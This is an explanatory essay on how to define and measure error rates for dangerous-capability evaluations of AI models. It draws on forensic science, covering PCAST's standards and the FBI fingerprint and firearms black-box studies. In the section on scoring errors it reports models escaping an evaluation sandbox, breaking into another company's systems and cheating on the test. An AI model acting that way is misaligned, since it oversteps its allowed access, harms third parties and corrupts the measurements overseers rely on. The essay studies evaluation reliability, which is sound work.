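# Error rates and validity of dangerous-capability evaluations when the deployment population is unknown

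## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation claim, and what would count as an error?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research done without human researchers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most advanced models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own tests. The results influence whether a developer releases a model and with what safeguards.

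Courts ask how often a forensic method, such as fingerprint comparison, gives a wrong answer. People who rely on dangerous-capability evaluations have the same reason to ask. But "wrong answer" can mean several things here, and evaluators can measure some of them far more easily than others.

### From test to verdict

Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that evaluators mark against a key. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must break into a practice computer system and retrieve hidden text. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work either with the model or with only the other resources they have, and the uplift is how much better the group with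 the model does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that evaluators can finish a round of benchmarks within days, while red-teaming and uplift trials take longer and probe complex scenarios more deeply.

None of these tests directly measures whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. The developer has to make that judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at AI systems that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses two levels. A model with High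 capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the steps that lead from a test to a decision. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or resolves the risk before going on. If it fails, the evaluators infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability. That inference holds only if the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm and the proxy is a necessary step, so that a model which fails the proxy would fail the real task too. Elicitation must also be adequate, meaning that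 the evaluators used the prompting, tools, training and effort needed to bring out the most the model can do.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a few ways developers argue for clearing a model. The easiest is to show that the new model scores below one they have already judged safe. They may also show that it lacks some skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The most demanding is to have novices attempt a safe version of the core steps of an attack, with and without the model, and show that the model makes little difference. If the earlier model was cleared by mistake, the new model's clearance rests on the same mistake. Experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, and a small trial can miss a real effect because of statistical noise.

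People weigh all this evidence, mostly without a fixed formula. Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that in August 2026, evaluations and expert assessments of the company's model Astra supported only a "cannot rule out" verdict at the Critical level. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the model over the threshold. This flexibility is defensible while models change so fast, but it makes an error rate hard to define, because an error rate describes a repeatable procedure and a series of fresh judgements is only loosely one procedure.

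### Three different errors

A scoring error is a wrong mark on one answer or task. The answer key may be wrong, or a grader may reject a sound protocol. With agents, the scorer can also credit a success the model reached in an unintended way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. A scorer that checked only final answers would have credited them with exercises they had not solved. It would still have been correct to infer from the inflated scores that the models had serious hacking ability, because the break-in demonstrated it.

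Evaluators can estimate one part of scoring error by having several graders mark the same answers independently. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes this consistency from whether the test measures the intended capability. Graders can agree on how to mark every answer even when the questions are irrelevant to that capability.

Sampling error arises because a test contains only some of the questions that evaluators could have asked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. If the set had 200 questions, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 53% to 67%. The interval describes how the model would probably do on other questions from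 the same pool, and more questions would narrow it. Attackers' tasks do not come from that pool, so the interval does not describe how the model would do on them.

A wrong verdict is a false conclusion about the model itself. The same paper by Barnett and Thiergart gives an example that is now a couple of years old. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator who had used the 5% result to declare GPT-4 Turbo incapable of exploiting such flaws would have been wrong, even with every answer correctly marked and a very narrow confidence interval.

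The people who decide whether to release a model act on the evaluation's verdict, so they need to know the rate of wrong verdicts. Scoring and sampling errors contribute to that rate, but evaluators can nearly eliminate both and still clear a dangerous model. Getting from a score to a verdict requires an argument, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, rarely make that argument explicit.

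### Misses, false alarms and the meaning of a clearance

If every verdict is either "over the threshold" or "below it", there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict: over the threshold | Correct detection | False alarm (false positive) |
| Verdict: below the threshold | Miss (false negative) | Correct clearance |

Sensitivity is the share of models with the capability that the evaluation detects. Specificity is the share of models without the capability that the evaluation clears. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity.

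An evaluation needs both sensitivity and specificity, because a rule that always gives the same verdict gets a perfect score on one of them. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows this with R-Judge, a set of 571 records of which 52.7% are labelled "unsafe". A rule that calls every record "unsafe" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Its F1, a common summary score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, is 0.690. Five of the 21 models compared scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

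Even low error rates don't establish how likely a cleared model is to be below the danger threshold. If a hypothetical evaluation with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity were run on 100 models, the results would depend on how many of them were actually over the threshold.

| | 10 of 100 over the threshold | 50 of 100 over the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models detected | 8 | 40 |
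| Dangerous models cleared (misses) | 2 | 10 |
| Safe models flagged (false alarms) | 9 | 5 |
| Safe models cleared | 81 | 45 |
| All models cleared | 83 | 55 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 2.4% | 18% |

With 10 dangerous models, the evaluation clears 83 and 2 of those are dangerous. With 50, it clears 55 and 10 of those are dangerous. The error rates have not moved, but the risk behind a clearance is more than seven times as high. In general, if *p* is the share of models over the threshold, the share of cleared models that are dangerous is

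*p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

Flags, by contrast, are more reliable in the right column, where 5 of the 45 flagged models are false alarms, than in the left, where 9 of 17 are.

Nobody knows *p* for the next generation of models, and it probably rises as models improve. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Two months later, both models in the GPT-6.2 release were at that level, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A long record of harmless clearances from weaker models is therefore poor support for the next clearance, even if the evaluation has not become worse.

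For simplicity, the example also assumes that the evaluation has one fixed sensitivity. A test that catches every model far above a threshold may miss most of those just above it, so the measured sensitivity depends on which models the evaluators tried. Anthropic allowed for this in an earlier (2025) version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which it assessed whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that extrapolation from benchmark scores gets less reliable as models approach a threshold.

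If evaluators lower the threshold for concern, they catch more dangerous models but also flag more safe ones. The Forum thinks developers may reasonably accept this trade-off when choosing which models to test further, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra round of testing. It is doubtful that the evaluations themselves are this cautious, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating worst-case risks.

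### The missing ground truth

To fill in a table like the one above for real models, someone must know which models have the capability. This correct answer, known independently of the test being judged, is called the ground truth. For a weapons threshold, the direct way to get it would be to give the model to people with basic training and see whether they could build and use a weapon. No one wants to run that experiment, and it would be illegal.

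Evaluators therefore use proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in simulation. Different proxies can give different results. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a 153-person trial in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage task. Neither study directly measures whether a model crosses a weapons threshold, and an evaluator's conclusion could depend on which one they rely on.

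Outcomes after release provide limited evidence of whether an evaluation was right. A catastrophe involving a cleared model would reveal a missed danger, but a year without one would not confirm the clearance, since perhaps no one capable tried, or other safeguards stopped them. False alarms are also hard to confirm, because a flagged model is released with extra safeguards and no one sees what people would have done without them. The evidence is stronger when the test task is the feared act or close to it. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it can, so Barnett and Thiergart treat successes as a lower bound on capability. They see no comparable way to establish an upper bound, which a clearance requires.

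### Validity

Without ground truth, evaluators must support a verdict indirectly, by arguing that the test is valid for the claim they base on it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, stress that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. For example, high accuracy on Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Evaluators need more evidence as the gap widens between what they measured and what they claim.

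Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from automated driving, where companies can count crashes and disengagements accurately without measuring whether the car drives safely under specified conditions. A biology quiz can have the same defect if the real obstacle for an attacker is hands-on laboratory skill.

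A result has internal validity if it is sound within the test setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in an uplift trial, members of the control group may use an AI model on the side, or the developer may update the model halfway through. If the control group uses a model, the trial would understate the uplift and might miss a dangerous capability.

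External validity is whether the result holds for people, settings, versions of the treatment and outcomes other than those tested. Even a flawless trial with undergraduates can give a government little evidence about a well-funded group with trained biologists.

Whether a test's limitation makes its score wrong depends on what the evaluators claim to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers a limit on how much text an agent may process during a task. If evaluators claim to measure what the model can do, the limit makes the measurement invalid. If they claim only to measure the model under that limit, the score is valid but may not apply to users who let the agent process more text.

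Criterion validity, another common check, compares a test with an accepted standard for the same property. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) omits this check when reviewing evidence on properties such as situational awareness, because no accepted standard exists for them.

### The deployment population

For a release decision, an evaluation has external validity if its result holds for the deployment population: the model's users, purposes, inputs, tools and settings after release. All five affect what the model can accomplish. Users range from novices to state programmes, and CSIS points out that each starts with different expertise, money and equipment, so a model that is harmless with one user can be dangerous with another. Purposes determine which capabilities matter. Inputs include prompts, files and attempts to get around refusals.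 Tools include scaffolding and other AI models that make up for the model's weaknesses. Settings include the time available and the safeguards in force.

To sample from a population, researchers must be able to draw its members with known probabilities. Before release, the deployment population does not exist, and the users of most concern would not volunteer for a study. Changes to access rules can also alter the population quickly. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had begun openly selling models with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that capabilities out of reach at launch may become accessible months later through better prompting or software.

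The product itself may still be changing while testers work on it. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested several variants with different safeguards and found that one with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model was released on November 17. Evidence on real users could only start to arrive after the release. Before a release, evaluators can write down which contexts, populations and deployment settings their test does not represent well, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks them to do.

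## What does forensic science mean by a known error rate?

Forensic examiners, like AI evaluators, seldom learn for certain whether their conclusions were correct, such as whether a suspect left the fingerprint attributed to them. Researchers have still measured error rates in some forensic fields by giving examiners test samples whose source the researchers already knew. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), an influential and much disputed report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes how to do this.

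### Why courts ask for an error rate

For much of the twentieth century, American judges assessed scientific evidence by whether its method had gained "general acceptance" in its field, rather than by its error rate. The test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained that acceptance. This test largely leaves a profession to judge its own methods.

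In 1993, the Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for expert testimony in federal courts with a broader one, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The Court required trial judges to decide whether the reasoning behind the testimony is scientifically valid. It listed five factors for them to consider: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its "known or potential" rate of error, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. The Court also called the inquiry flexible, so a judge may admit a method whose error rate is unknown.

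*Daubert* interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since 2000 the rule has required, among other things, that expert testimony come from "reliable principles and methods" and that the expert apply them reliably to the facts of the case. Some courts had been leaving doubts about a method for jurors to weigh. Under an amendment that took effect in December 2023, the side offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. The committee behind the amendment added in its notes that judges ruling on forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. According to PCAST, more than half of the states had similar rules in 2016, while the rest still used versions of *Frye*.

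Without a measured rate, jurors are likely to trust a match far too much. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors put the chance of a false fingerprint match at about 1 in 5.5 million. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an even lower figure, 1 in 11 million, on the basis that the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. That record is evidence of a low error rate only if the FBI learned of every mistake. A developer that estimated its miss rate by counting known catastrophes would be reasoning the same way.

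By 2016, DNA tests had exonerated 342 convicted people, many of whom had faced faulty forensic testimony at trial. In 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner concluded with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon man who had nothing to do with the attack.

The National Research Council reviewed forensic science at the request of Congress and published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. It blamed the field's problems more on systemic weaknesses than on a few bad analysts. The Council found that many disciplines that compare marks or features had no well-defined way to determine their error rates. It wrote that evidence such as bitemarks and toolmarks was reaching criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation".

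### A method that works and an examiner who uses it properly

In 2015, President Obama asked PCAST what more scientists could do. Its members decided that judges needed a clearer account of what validation involves, so they distinguished two standards and tied each to a clause of Rule 702.

A method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it can be reliable. It must be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners agree), and accurate, both for samples that share a source and for samples that don't. Researchers must have measured all three, and the levels must be good enough for the intended use.

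Validity as applied requires that the examiner has shown in proficiency tests that they can use the method, and that they actually followed it in the case at hand. The examiner should also report the error rates from the foundational studies and show that the samples in those studies are relevant to the evidence in the case. An AI evaluation can lack foundational validity because the method cannot detect the dangerous capability, or lack validity as applied because the team using a sound method had too little time for elicitation.

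Researchers establish a method's foundational validity differently depending on how much judgment the method involves. PCAST calls a method objective if its instructions are precise enough for a machine, or a person exercising little or no judgment, to carry out. Analysis of DNA from a single person is objective in this sense, so researchers can check each laboratory step separately and use genetic databases to estimate how often two people's profiles would match.

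Fingerprint comparison is subjective. The examiner compares a latent print, the often partial or smudged mark someone left on an object, with an exemplar, a cleaner print from a known person. Some examiners want eight or twelve fairly rare features in common before they declare an identification, while others use no fixed number. Some exclude a suspect because of one unexplained difference, while others discount differences if they see enough similarities. Researchers can't validate these steps one by one because the profession has never fully specified them.

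PCAST treats the procedure as a "black box" inside the examiner's head. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many samples of known origin, and the researchers count the wrong conclusions without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST accepts no substitute for such studies. It doesn't count long experience as validation, because examiners rarely find out from casework that they were wrong.

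By the same definition, a developer uses a subjective method to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, since people weigh the evidence without a fixed formula. If PCAST's argument carries over, validating such decisions would mean testing the evaluators on models whose capabilities someone else already knows.

PCAST also sets conditions for the study. The samples must resemble the evidence in real cases. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. The researchers must fix their design and analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome, and make their data available. Separate groups must also reach similar results.

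The test format can also distort the measured error rate. In a closed-set test, unlike in casework, the true source is always among the options, so an examiner can do well by choosing the closest match. PCAST found that closed-set studies of firearms examiners, who match ammunition to guns, underestimated the false-positive rate at least a hundredfold.

### The FBI/Noblis fingerprint study

The FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis ran the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). The study tested 169 practising examiners. Most were volunteers, their median experience was ten years, and 83% were certified fingerprint examiners.

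The researchers used 356 latent prints, from 165 fingers of 21 people, and 484 exemplars. They combined these into 744 pairs. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger, and in the other 224 they came from different fingers. Fingerprint specialists picked the latents and their true matches from a larger collection to cover a broad range of quality, including some latents that examiners might well consider unusable.

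For the different-finger pairs, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people and deliberately chose difficult comparisons from the results. A database search returns the prints that look most like the latent, and a search of this kind had led the FBI to Mayfield.

Each examiner received about 100 pairs, on average 69 from the same finger and 33 from different fingers. Software displayed the latent first, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to use. If it was, the exemplar appeared, and the examiner declared an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners could not go back to earlier pairs. They had several weeks to complete the test. The researchers asked them to be as diligent as in casework, but the examiners knew they were being tested.

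The main error rates cover latent prints that the examiner judged good enough to support an identification. Five examiners made a total of six false identifications in 4,083 such comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false-positive rate of 0.15%, or about 1 in 680. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger, or about 1 in 13. Most examiners (85%) made at least one false exclusion, although 65% said they were unaware of having made one since their training.

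Ulery and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a professional culture that treats a false identification as the more serious mistake. It can help to convict an innocent person, and courts care most about the false-positive rate. The priorities are different for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a miss can put a dangerous model into use. The fingerprint study is a warning that a profession can make one kind of error very rare while making the other about fifty times as often. A later study of 226 palm-print examiners also found more misses than false identifications, with a false-positive rate of 0.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.5%, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*.

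Even the 7.5% figure makes examiners look better at finding matches than they were. PCAST reports a sensitivity of 92.5% by subtracting the false exclusions from 100%, but many of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive rather than identifications. Ulery and colleagues' percentages imply that examiners identified only about three in five of the same-finger pairs.

How far a conclusion can be trusted depends on the mix of samples, as it does with clearances of AI models. Same-finger pairs made up 59% of the comparisons used to calculate the main error rates. With that mix, 99.8% of identifications were correct, but only 88.9% of exclusions were.

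About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 of the pairs they had already compared. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) found in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* that the examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changed answers became inconclusive.

### From six errors to "1 in 306"

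PCAST made two adjustments to the false-positive rate of 1 in 680, both upward, to get the figure it would have an expert give a jury.

The first concerns inconclusive answers. PCAST excluded 455 of them, reasoning that a prosecutor will normally present a definite conclusion. The remaining 3,628 comparisons contained six errors, a rate of 0.17%, or about 1 in 604.

The second change allows for chance, since a different batch of comparisons might have produced three false identifications, or ten. PCAST therefore calculated an upper 95% confidence limit, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the result. At that rate, a study of this size would produce six or fewer errors only 5% of the time.

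| Supposed true rate | Expected errors in 3,628 comparisons | Chance of six or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 604 | 6.0 | 61% |
| 1 in 400 | 9.1 | 20% |
| 1 in 306 | 11.9 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 18.1 | 0.1% |

In symbols, with *x* errors in *n* comparisons, the limit is the rate *p* that solves

Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* comparisons out of *n*. For *x* = 6 and *n* = 3,628, *p* is about 0.33%, or 1 in 306. Strictly, the 95% describes the procedure. If researchers repeated such studies many times and computed a limit each time, the limit would fall below the true rate in no more than 5% of them.

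PCAST wants experts to report the upper limit because the worst mistake would be to make the method sound more accurate than it is. The limit also reflects the size of the study. In one pilot study, examiners made 1 false identification in 43 conclusive comparisons (2.3%), with an upper limit of 11%. In a larger study, they made 17 in 711 (2.4%), with an upper limit of 3.5%.

The formula assumes that every comparison is an independent trial with the same chance of error, which was not true of the FBI study. Each examiner judged many pairs, and an average of 23 examiners saw each pair. Two of the six errors involved the same latent. Four of the five latents that led to errors came from galvanised metal, a surface that was much less common among the other latents. Clustered errors like these provide less information than the same number of unrelated errors, so the uncertainty is probably wider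 than PCAST's limit suggests.

In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 volunteer examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. A few examiners made most of the errors, so the researchers used a statistical model (the beta-binomial) that lets the error rate differ between examiners. For bullets, they estimated a false-positive rate of 0.656%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305% to 1.42%.

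A confidence limit does not account for differences between studies. The only other properly designed fingerprint study that PCAST found came from the Miami-Dade police in 2014. Examiners there made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper limit of 1 in 18. That error rate is far above the FBI study's upper limit, even though the Miami-Dade researchers had not searched a large database for similar prints.

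The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of the 42 errors were clerical. Without those, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1 in 73. PCAST refused to remove them, because researchers who are allowed to discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. I find that rule hard to fault, but it leaves open how much of the gap comes from clerical errors rather than mistaken comparisons.

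### Objections from practitioners and prosecutors

Amie Ely, of the National Association of Attorneys General, wrote that the PCAST report did not bind prosecutors or courts, but that defence attorneys might use its arguments. On the day the report was published, the Justice Department claimed that PCAST had ignored numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria, and that this omission discredited the report.

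PCAST asked for the missing studies, and 26 organisations and individuals replied. They cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Justice Department told PCAST in late December 2016 that it had no further studies to offer, according to an addendum approved in January 2017 (PCAST, 2017). None of the replies contained a properly designed black-box study that changed PCAST's conclusions.

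Many forensic organisations disagreed with PCAST on a more basic point. They valued black-box studies but thought other evidence could also establish a method's validity: research showing that fingerprints or shoe soles vary enormously, examiners' experience, or professional training and accreditation. PCAST replied that none of these shows how often examiners get the answer right. Even if every fingerprint were unique, examiners might still confuse two smudged ones.

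One group compared forensic science to medicine, where doctors often act on experience without firm evidence. PCAST answered that doctors treat patients with their consent and for their benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires a doctor's methods to be reliable. Specialists in hair comparison conceded that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made the discipline less scientific, while PCAST considered the missing rate the central problem.

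Mark Perlin, who developed a program for interpreting mixed DNA samples, argued that it needed no empirical testing because its mathematics made it impossible to implicate someone wrongly. PCAST agreed that the mathematics was sound but pointed out that the program's assumptions about DNA profiles could be false. In a New York murder case, Perlin's program and a competing program had reached different conclusions about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA.

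The Justice Department also argued that a second examiner's check makes errors much rarer, because the chance of both examiners erring is the product of their error rates. This is true only if the examiners err independently, which the FBI study can be used to partly check. If false exclusions were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, about three times as often, because some pairs mislead many examiners. The department's argument is stronger for false identifications, since no two examiners made the same one, but six errors are too few to be confident that such errors are independent. Two AI evaluation teams that share a weak elicitation method could likewise miss the same capability.

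PCAST conceded the most to a committee of fingerprint specialists, who feared that black-box studies would use up money needed to study how examiners reach their decisions and to develop objective methods. It agreed that, once researchers have validated a subjective method, further black-box studies are probably less valuable than work on an objective replacement. A field with an unvalidated method could also stop using it in testimony and go straight to developing an objective one.

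I think PCAST was right that only testing can establish an error rate, but its line between valid and invalid methods is easier to dispute. It accepted fingerprint comparison based on two studies, one with an observed false-positive rate of 1 in 24. The one suitable study of firearms comparison had a lower rate, 1 in 66, but PCAST found that the method did not qualify as valid because no second group had reproduced the result. This makes sense if "valid" means that scientists have measured and replicated a rate, but it makes the label a poor guide to which method makes fewer mistakes. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* treats validity as a matter of degree, which fits this evidence better.

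### When an error rate counts as known

PCAST's criteria, and the arguments over particular studies, suggest five conditions for calling an error rate known.

An error rate applies to a specific task, so the task must be defined. The FBI study measured the rate for examiners working alone, comparing one latent print with one exemplar on a screen. In practice, checks by colleagues might lower the rate, and exposure to biasing details of a case might raise it. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the definition would have to include the capability threshold, the elicitation method, and the rule for turning results into a verdict. If evaluators change any of these, an error rate measured under the old procedure may no longer apply.

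Someone must also know the ground truth independently of the method. Researchers usually prepare the samples themselves, but a better method can sometimes supply the answers later. FBI scientists reported in 2002 that they had used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which examiners had found hairs indistinguishable under a microscope. In nine of them, or 11%, the hairs came from different people. Court verdicts are a much weaker standard because a court can convict the wrong person, but researchers in one bitemark study used them to score dentists' judgments.

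A known error rate requires enough independent trials of the conclusion that people will rely on. A thousand questions put to one AI model may yield a precise score, but they count as only one trial for the error rate of verdicts, because they produce one verdict about one model.

The samples must be relevant to the cases in which people will use the rate. An examiner who applies the error rate from the FBI study to a badly smudged print should be able to show that the study included prints of similar quality.

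Anyone who reports the rate must also state its uncertainty, including any disagreement between studies. For fingerprint analysis, PCAST recommended telling jurors that only two properly designed studies existed, and that the false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one and 1 in 18 according to the other.

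## Why do forensic error rates depend on representative samples?

An overall error rate is an average over easy and hard cases, so it changes when the mix changes, even if the examiners' skill stays the same. Test samples must therefore resemble real cases, as PCAST's rule requires.

Medical regulators apply this rule to diagnostic tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants accuracy estimates that hold for a test's "intended use population", the patients on whom doctors will use it. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, cite 2007 guidance in which the FDA recommends testing people across the whole range of disease states and warns that an unrepresentative sample can bias the estimate.

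Suppose a scan detects 95% of large tumours but only 60% of small ones. In a hospital study where 80% of the tumours are large, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. In a screening programme where only 30% are large, its sensitivity falls to 70.5%, so the same scan, read by the same doctors, misses 29.5% of tumours instead of 12%.

The overall error rate is Σ *wᵢeᵢ*, where *eᵢ* is the error rate on cases of type *i* and *wᵢ* is the share of cases of that type. If a study covers every type but in the wrong proportions, statisticians can correct the result by using the true shares, if they know them. They can't correct for a type the study left out, because nobody has measured its error rate. The same is true of a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the types are kinds of user and task instead of kinds of tumour.

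### Three populations, three lists

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. A study of their accuracy has to sample the examiners, the guns and ammunition, and the conditions in which examiners work. Those conditions include the time available, the laboratory's rules, checks by colleagues, and what the examiner knows about the case.

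Researchers need a list of each population, or at least a good description of it, before they can sample it. Without one, they can't work out each member's chance of selection or check whether a convenience sample resembles the population. Cuellar and colleagues therefore want researchers to document the guns and ammunition that criminals use before drawing a random or systematic sample, which doesn't have to include every model.

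It is hard to compile a list of forensic examiners. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, point out that few US states set minimum requirements for examiners, and that two days of formal training can be enough to qualify someone as an expert witness in a forensic discipline. They suggest sampling courts, listing each court's criminal cases from the past year, and tracing the experts who testified. A pilot in one state showed that this was possible but difficult. The future users of an AI model are even harder to list, since no court or registry has their names.

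### The FBI/Ames study

The FBI/Ames study, the test of 173 firearms examiners mentioned earlier, took a lot of work but still lacked a representative sample. The FBI Laboratory designed and funded it. The Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, sent out the samples and scored the answers. It kept the staff who dealt with examiners apart from those who knew the ground truth.

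Monson, Smith and Bajic (2022) explain in *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* that they wanted difficult comparisons. They chose Beretta, Ruger and Jimenez pistols, most with consecutively manufactured parts, because such parts can leave very similar marks. They fired steel-cased ammunition, which takes fainter marks than the more common brass. In each comparison, the examiner received one questioned item and two items from a single gun, and all three came from guns of the same make and model. About a third of the sets were true matches, but the share varied between packets so that examiners could not guess it.

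Each packet held 15 bullet comparisons and 15 cartridge-case comparisons, and the plan was for every examiner to complete six packets. According to *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), examiners made 20,130 comparisons in all. The 8,640 that measured accuracy gave these results:

| | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False identifications | 20 of 2,842 | 26 of 2,835 |
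| Estimated false-positive rate (95% interval) | 0.656% (0.305–1.42%) | 0.933% (0.548–1.57%) |
| False exclusions | 41 of 1,405 | 25 of 1,420 |
| Estimated false-negative rate (95% interval) | 2.87% (1.89–4.26%) | 1.87% (1.16–2.99%) |

Monson and colleagues suggest that these rates may be an upper bound on errors in casework, because real evidence is usually less challenging. Examiners also worked without their laboratories' usual quality checks, which might have caught some mistakes. But other conditions made the study easier than casework, so the rates may not be an upper bound. Most of the guns were new, and the researchers discarded bullets that had been deformed in the water tank used to catch them, whereas bullets from crime scenes often arrive damaged.

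The mix of answers in the FBI/Ames study also differed from casework. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) asked 79 examiners about their casework, and the median examiner reported making an identification in 65% of it. In the FBI/Ames study, only about 26% of bullet comparisons ended in an identification. The survey also found that a bullet examination most often took two to four hours and a cartridge-case examination one to two. At that pace, a single packet in the FBI/Ames study would have taken at least 45 hours. This estimate is probably too high, because a casework examination can involve several comparisons, but it helps to explain why many volunteers gave up.

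### Who volunteered

Researchers cannot force examiners to take part in a study, and Monson and colleagues accepted that some selection bias was nearly unavoidable. In their design paper, they limited participation to members of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) who worked in accredited public laboratories.

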